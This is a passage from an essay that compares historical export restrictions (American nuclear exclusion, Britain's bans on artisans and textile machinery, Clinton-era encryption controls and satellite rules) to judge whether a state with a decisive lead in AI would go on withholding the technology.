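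On 8 December 1953 Eisenhower proposed what became known as Atoms for Peace, under which countries with nuclear material would contribute some of it to an international agency for use in medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. Amodei cites this programme as a model for sharing AI's benefits. But Eisenhower made his offer four years after the American nuclear monopoly had ended and four months after the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device. Washington was competing with Moscow for the goodwill of other countries, which a hegemon would not have to do.

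Atoms for Peace did not end the exclusion either. Before the 1956 talks on the agency's statute, Eisenhower's adviser Harold Stassen said the American priority was to "prevent, retard, or minimize" other countries' weapons programmes. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich quotes him in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), a collection of reviews of recent work on nuclear history. The United States shared reactors and isotopes so that other countries would accept inspection and not build bombs. Scholars often argue that the programme helped some of them towards a bomb.

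Washington occasionally helped Moscow directly with nuclear technology. In Mallaby's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in Biden's White House, recalls quiet cooperation on permissive action links, the locks that stop an unauthorised person from arming a warhead. A thief with a Soviet bomb would have endangered both countries, so Washington was willing to share this safety measure with its main rival while withholding almost everything else.

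Overall, the exclusion of the Soviet Union was a good guide to later policy and the promise to Britain was a poor one. One reason is that a president could continue the exclusion by doing nothing, whereas cooperation with Britain required officials to keep giving valuable information to a country they no longer needed. Congress had also put the exclusion in a public statute, while the promise was in a secret memorandum that most of the officials concerned had never seen.

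### Gavin on seven decades of nuclear exclusion

In *Strategies of Inhibition*, the historian Francis Gavin (2015) argues that the United States has tried since 1945 to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, and to limit the consequences where it failed. It has used treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action on "friend and foe alike". Gavin thinks this effort has been a main aim of American policy, separate from containing Communism and promoting open markets. It was meant to protect the United States from nuclear attack and preserve its freedom of action.

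Gavin's most distinctive evidence is how Washington treated its allies. It worked hard to prevent a West German or South Korean bomb, which it might have welcomed if it had cared only about the Soviet threat. Bell et al. (2023) count both cases among the policy's successes. Gavin adds in *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) that Washington often cooperated with the Soviet Union on this to the detriment of its own allies. According to the Belfer Center, after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, a committee of advisers to Lyndon Johnson helped prepare the way for the Nonproliferation Treaty, which the United States negotiated with Moscow.

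The policy also survived the Soviet collapse, the closest any of these cases comes to a great danger passing. Gavin cites a 2003 RAND report that found the planned American arsenal was larger than deterrence required and best suited to a first strike on Russian and Chinese nuclear forces. Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in Maddux's collection, observes that nonproliferation became more important after the Cold War because no other priority was as urgent. American diplomats pressed Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the Soviet warheads on their territory, while Congress paid to secure and dismantle them.

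After 1991 the United States was far stronger than any rival, yet it worked harder to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. This weakens the hope that a dominant power would relax once it was safe. The United States may not have felt safe, however, because even a small country with a nuclear bomb can threaten a superpower. Gavin's emphasis on freedom of action suggests a further motive, which would remain even if nobody was likely to attack, since a country with nuclear weapons is harder to coerce.

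Several reviewers think Gavin overstates the continuity of American nuclear policy. Nuti notes that the Eisenhower administration shared some nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in the late 1950s, and that congressional inspectors in 1960 found American control of those weapons dangerously weak. He thinks the United States turned to nonproliferation in the 1960s mainly because the Soviet Union was increasingly able to strike it, which made sharing control of nuclear weapons riskier. Later presidents also differed. Carter valued the Nonproliferation Treaty more than Nixon or Reagan did, but even his defence secretary, Harold Brown, said Washington would set aside its objections to Pakistan's programme "for the time being". After the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush agreed to a nuclear deal with India, which had never signed the treaty.

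When the United States failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, it still pressed them not to test the weapons or announce that they had them, according to an article by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller reviewed in the same collection. An observer in 1950 could therefore have correctly forecast that Washington would try to limit the spread of the bomb in every later decade, but would often have been wrong about how far it would go with a particular country.

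Gavin doubts that bureaucratic habit explains the American search for nuclear superiority, because the search has continued through many administrations and major changes in world politics. Porter could answer that shared beliefs among officials would produce the same continuity. Soviet behavior is more useful for choosing between these explanations. According to Nuti, Moscow objected to India's criticism of the Nonproliferation Treaty in the late 1960s, when it feared a West German bomb, but kept quiet about India's test in 1974, when West Germany had already joined the treaty. American policy towards its own partners alternated in much the same way. The two governments had very different institutions and ideals but behaved alike, which suggests that their position mattered more than their habits or type of government.

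Nuclear exclusion comes close to pooling, as defined earlier. It reliably predicted that a state would keep excluding others, but it was a poor sign of whether that state was generous or domineering.

### Britain's artisans and machines

Britain tried to keep its industrial skills at home for more than a century. From 1719 Parliament punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign manufacturers, and a worker who ignored an official order to return could lose the right to own land in Britain. Parliament banned exports of tools for making wool and silk in 1750 and for cotton and linen in 1774. The aim was commercial, since Parliament wanted other countries to buy British cloth instead of making their own.

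The laws failed to keep textile technology in Britain. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run cotton machinery in Derbyshire, left for America in 1789 and soon built a successful mill in Rhode Island. William Cockerill was making textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800, and his family's firm became one of the largest machine makers in Europe.

Parliament removed the bans in the decades after 1815, when Britain's industrial lead was at its greatest. In 1824, under Lord Liverpool, a committee led by the radical MP Joseph Hume recommended letting artisans leave, and Parliament repealed that ban the same year. It kept the ban on exporting machines, but the Board of Trade began to license exceptions, much as officials now review H200 sales case by case. Cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the best machines from their foreign competitors, while machine makers wanted to sell them. The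 machine makers won in 1843, when Robert Peel's government ended the ban as part of a wider move to free trade.

Anyone who predicted each year that Britain's ban on artisans emigrating would last another year would have been right for 104 of its 105 years. The prediction would have failed in the year that Britain, by then dominant, lifted the ban. Britain changed course because the costs of its bans had become easier to see, their benefits were doubtful, and manufacturers in a new industry wanted to export. Neither a lost war nor a change of ruling party explains the decision.

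When Parliament decided to open up, Britain sold the machines rather than giving them away. Britain was also willing to coerce weaker countries. Its navy had just forced China to open five ports to foreign trade and cede Hong Kong, under the Treaty of Nanking of August 1842. The repeal of 1824 therefore did not mean that Britain would refrain from coercing other countries.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War, the American government classed strong encryption as a munition because its intelligence agencies wanted to read foreign messages. In the early 1990s, companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. Americans could buy software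 at home with 128-bit keys, which have about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values.

The Clinton administration tried for several years to keep some control over encryption. In 1993 it proposed an encryption chip for which the government would hold spare keys. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's less strict system and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. Foreign customers had little reason to want such products, and companies abroad could write strong encryption themselves. In September 1999 the administration gave up most of the restrictions. From January 2000, companies could sell retail encryption of any strength to buyers almost anywhere, including China, after a technical review. Seven countries under embargo, such as Iran and North Korea,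 were still excluded.

The government made these changes because the controls had begun to harm American software companies without keeping strong encryption from foreigners. New leaders cannot explain the changes, since Clinton was president throughout. The danger had not passed either, since the FBI and the National Security Agency still wanted access to messages. Anyone who predicted in 1995, based on the government's record, that the exclusion would continue would have been wrong within five years.

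The intelligence agencies still had the same aim, however. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe a National Security Agency programme to weaken commercial encryption, partly by influencing the standards that companies use. A state can stop withholding a technology and still try to keep its advantage in another way.

### Satellites

In 1998 Congress decided to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and the change took effect in March 1999. President Clinton signed the defence act that contained it, although his administration had moved satellites to looser export controls less than three years earlier. The restrictions applied to buyers in every country, including allies, and lasted throughout George W. Bush's presidency.

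European manufacturers then built satellites without American parts, and some of these flew on Chinese rockets. In January 2013 Barack Obama signed the law that let him ease the rules, and in 2014 his administration moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list. This did not improve China's position, because the same law forbids exports of these satellites to China, North Korea and states that Washington regards as sponsors of terrorism.

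China was the reason for the original restriction, and the easing applied to other countries it had also affected. Congress had evidently concluded that excluding allies cost American companies more than it hurt China. The original restriction was an accurate guide to American policy toward these allies for fourteen years, until the easing, and it remains accurate for China.

### Comparing the cases

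The table separates the main target of a restriction from other countries where the outcomes differed.

| What the state withheld | From whom | What it did later | In office at the change | Would the earlier policy have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapon technology | Soviet Union | Continued to withhold it, and tried to stop other states from building bombs even after 1991 | No general change | Yes |
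| Atomic information | Britain | Cut off most of it in 1946 and restored access in 1958 | Truman, then Eisenhower | No: the wartime promise failed for twelve years |
| Artisans and machinery | All foreign countries | Ended the bans in 1824 and 1843, at the height of its lead | Liverpool, then Peel | No, after a century of being right |
| Strong encryption | Almost all foreign countries | Allowed retail sales to most of the world in 2000, including China | Clinton | No |
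| Commercial satellites | Allies and other friendly countries | Eased the rules in 2013 and 2014 | Obama | No, after fourteen years of being right |
| Commercial satellites | China | Kept the ban | Obama | Yes |

Neither view explains every case in the table well. The institutional view explains why the laws lasted so long, and why Britain's machinery ban and the satellite rules continued for years after their costs became clear. The realist view better explains when they ended, usually once rivals or customers could get the technology elsewhere or the leader needed an ally. The exclusions that persisted kept a military rival from getting technology with direct military uses, as both views would have predicted.

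If the main rival is France for the machinery ban and China or Russia for encryption, the state kept excluding its main rival in two of the four cases. This sample is too small to show whether continued exclusion is the exception or the rule. If we start by assuming that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, two cases out of four give a best estimate of 50%, with a 90% range of about 19% to 81%.

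Even this range is too narrow, because the cases are neither random nor independent. They were chosen by hand from well-known examples, and a restriction that officials quietly kept for decades is less likely to become well known than one whose repeal caused a fight. Three of the four are American, and two of those involved the same president and the same rival in the same decade. The answers in the last column also depend on judgement, and someone who counted what Snowden's documents revealed as a continuation of the encryption controls would change one "no" to a "yes".

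The leads in these cases were also much smaller than a decisive strategic advantage. France and Russia could still fight Britain in 1843, and the Soviet army limited what Washington could do with its nuclear monopoly. The United States of the 1990s was stronger than either of these earlier leaders, but it could not have ignored Russia's nuclear weapons.

In the three cases where the leader loosened its controls for most buyers, foreigners could also copy the technology or buy it from someone else. Slater could carry a machine's design in his head, and a competent programmer anywhere could write encryption software. The bomb was the hardest of the four technologies to copy, and Washington has never stopped withholding it. If a state had a decisive lead in AI, foreigners might be unable to copy its technology or buy an equivalent elsewhere, and the state would then lack the pressure that loosened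 the earlier controls.
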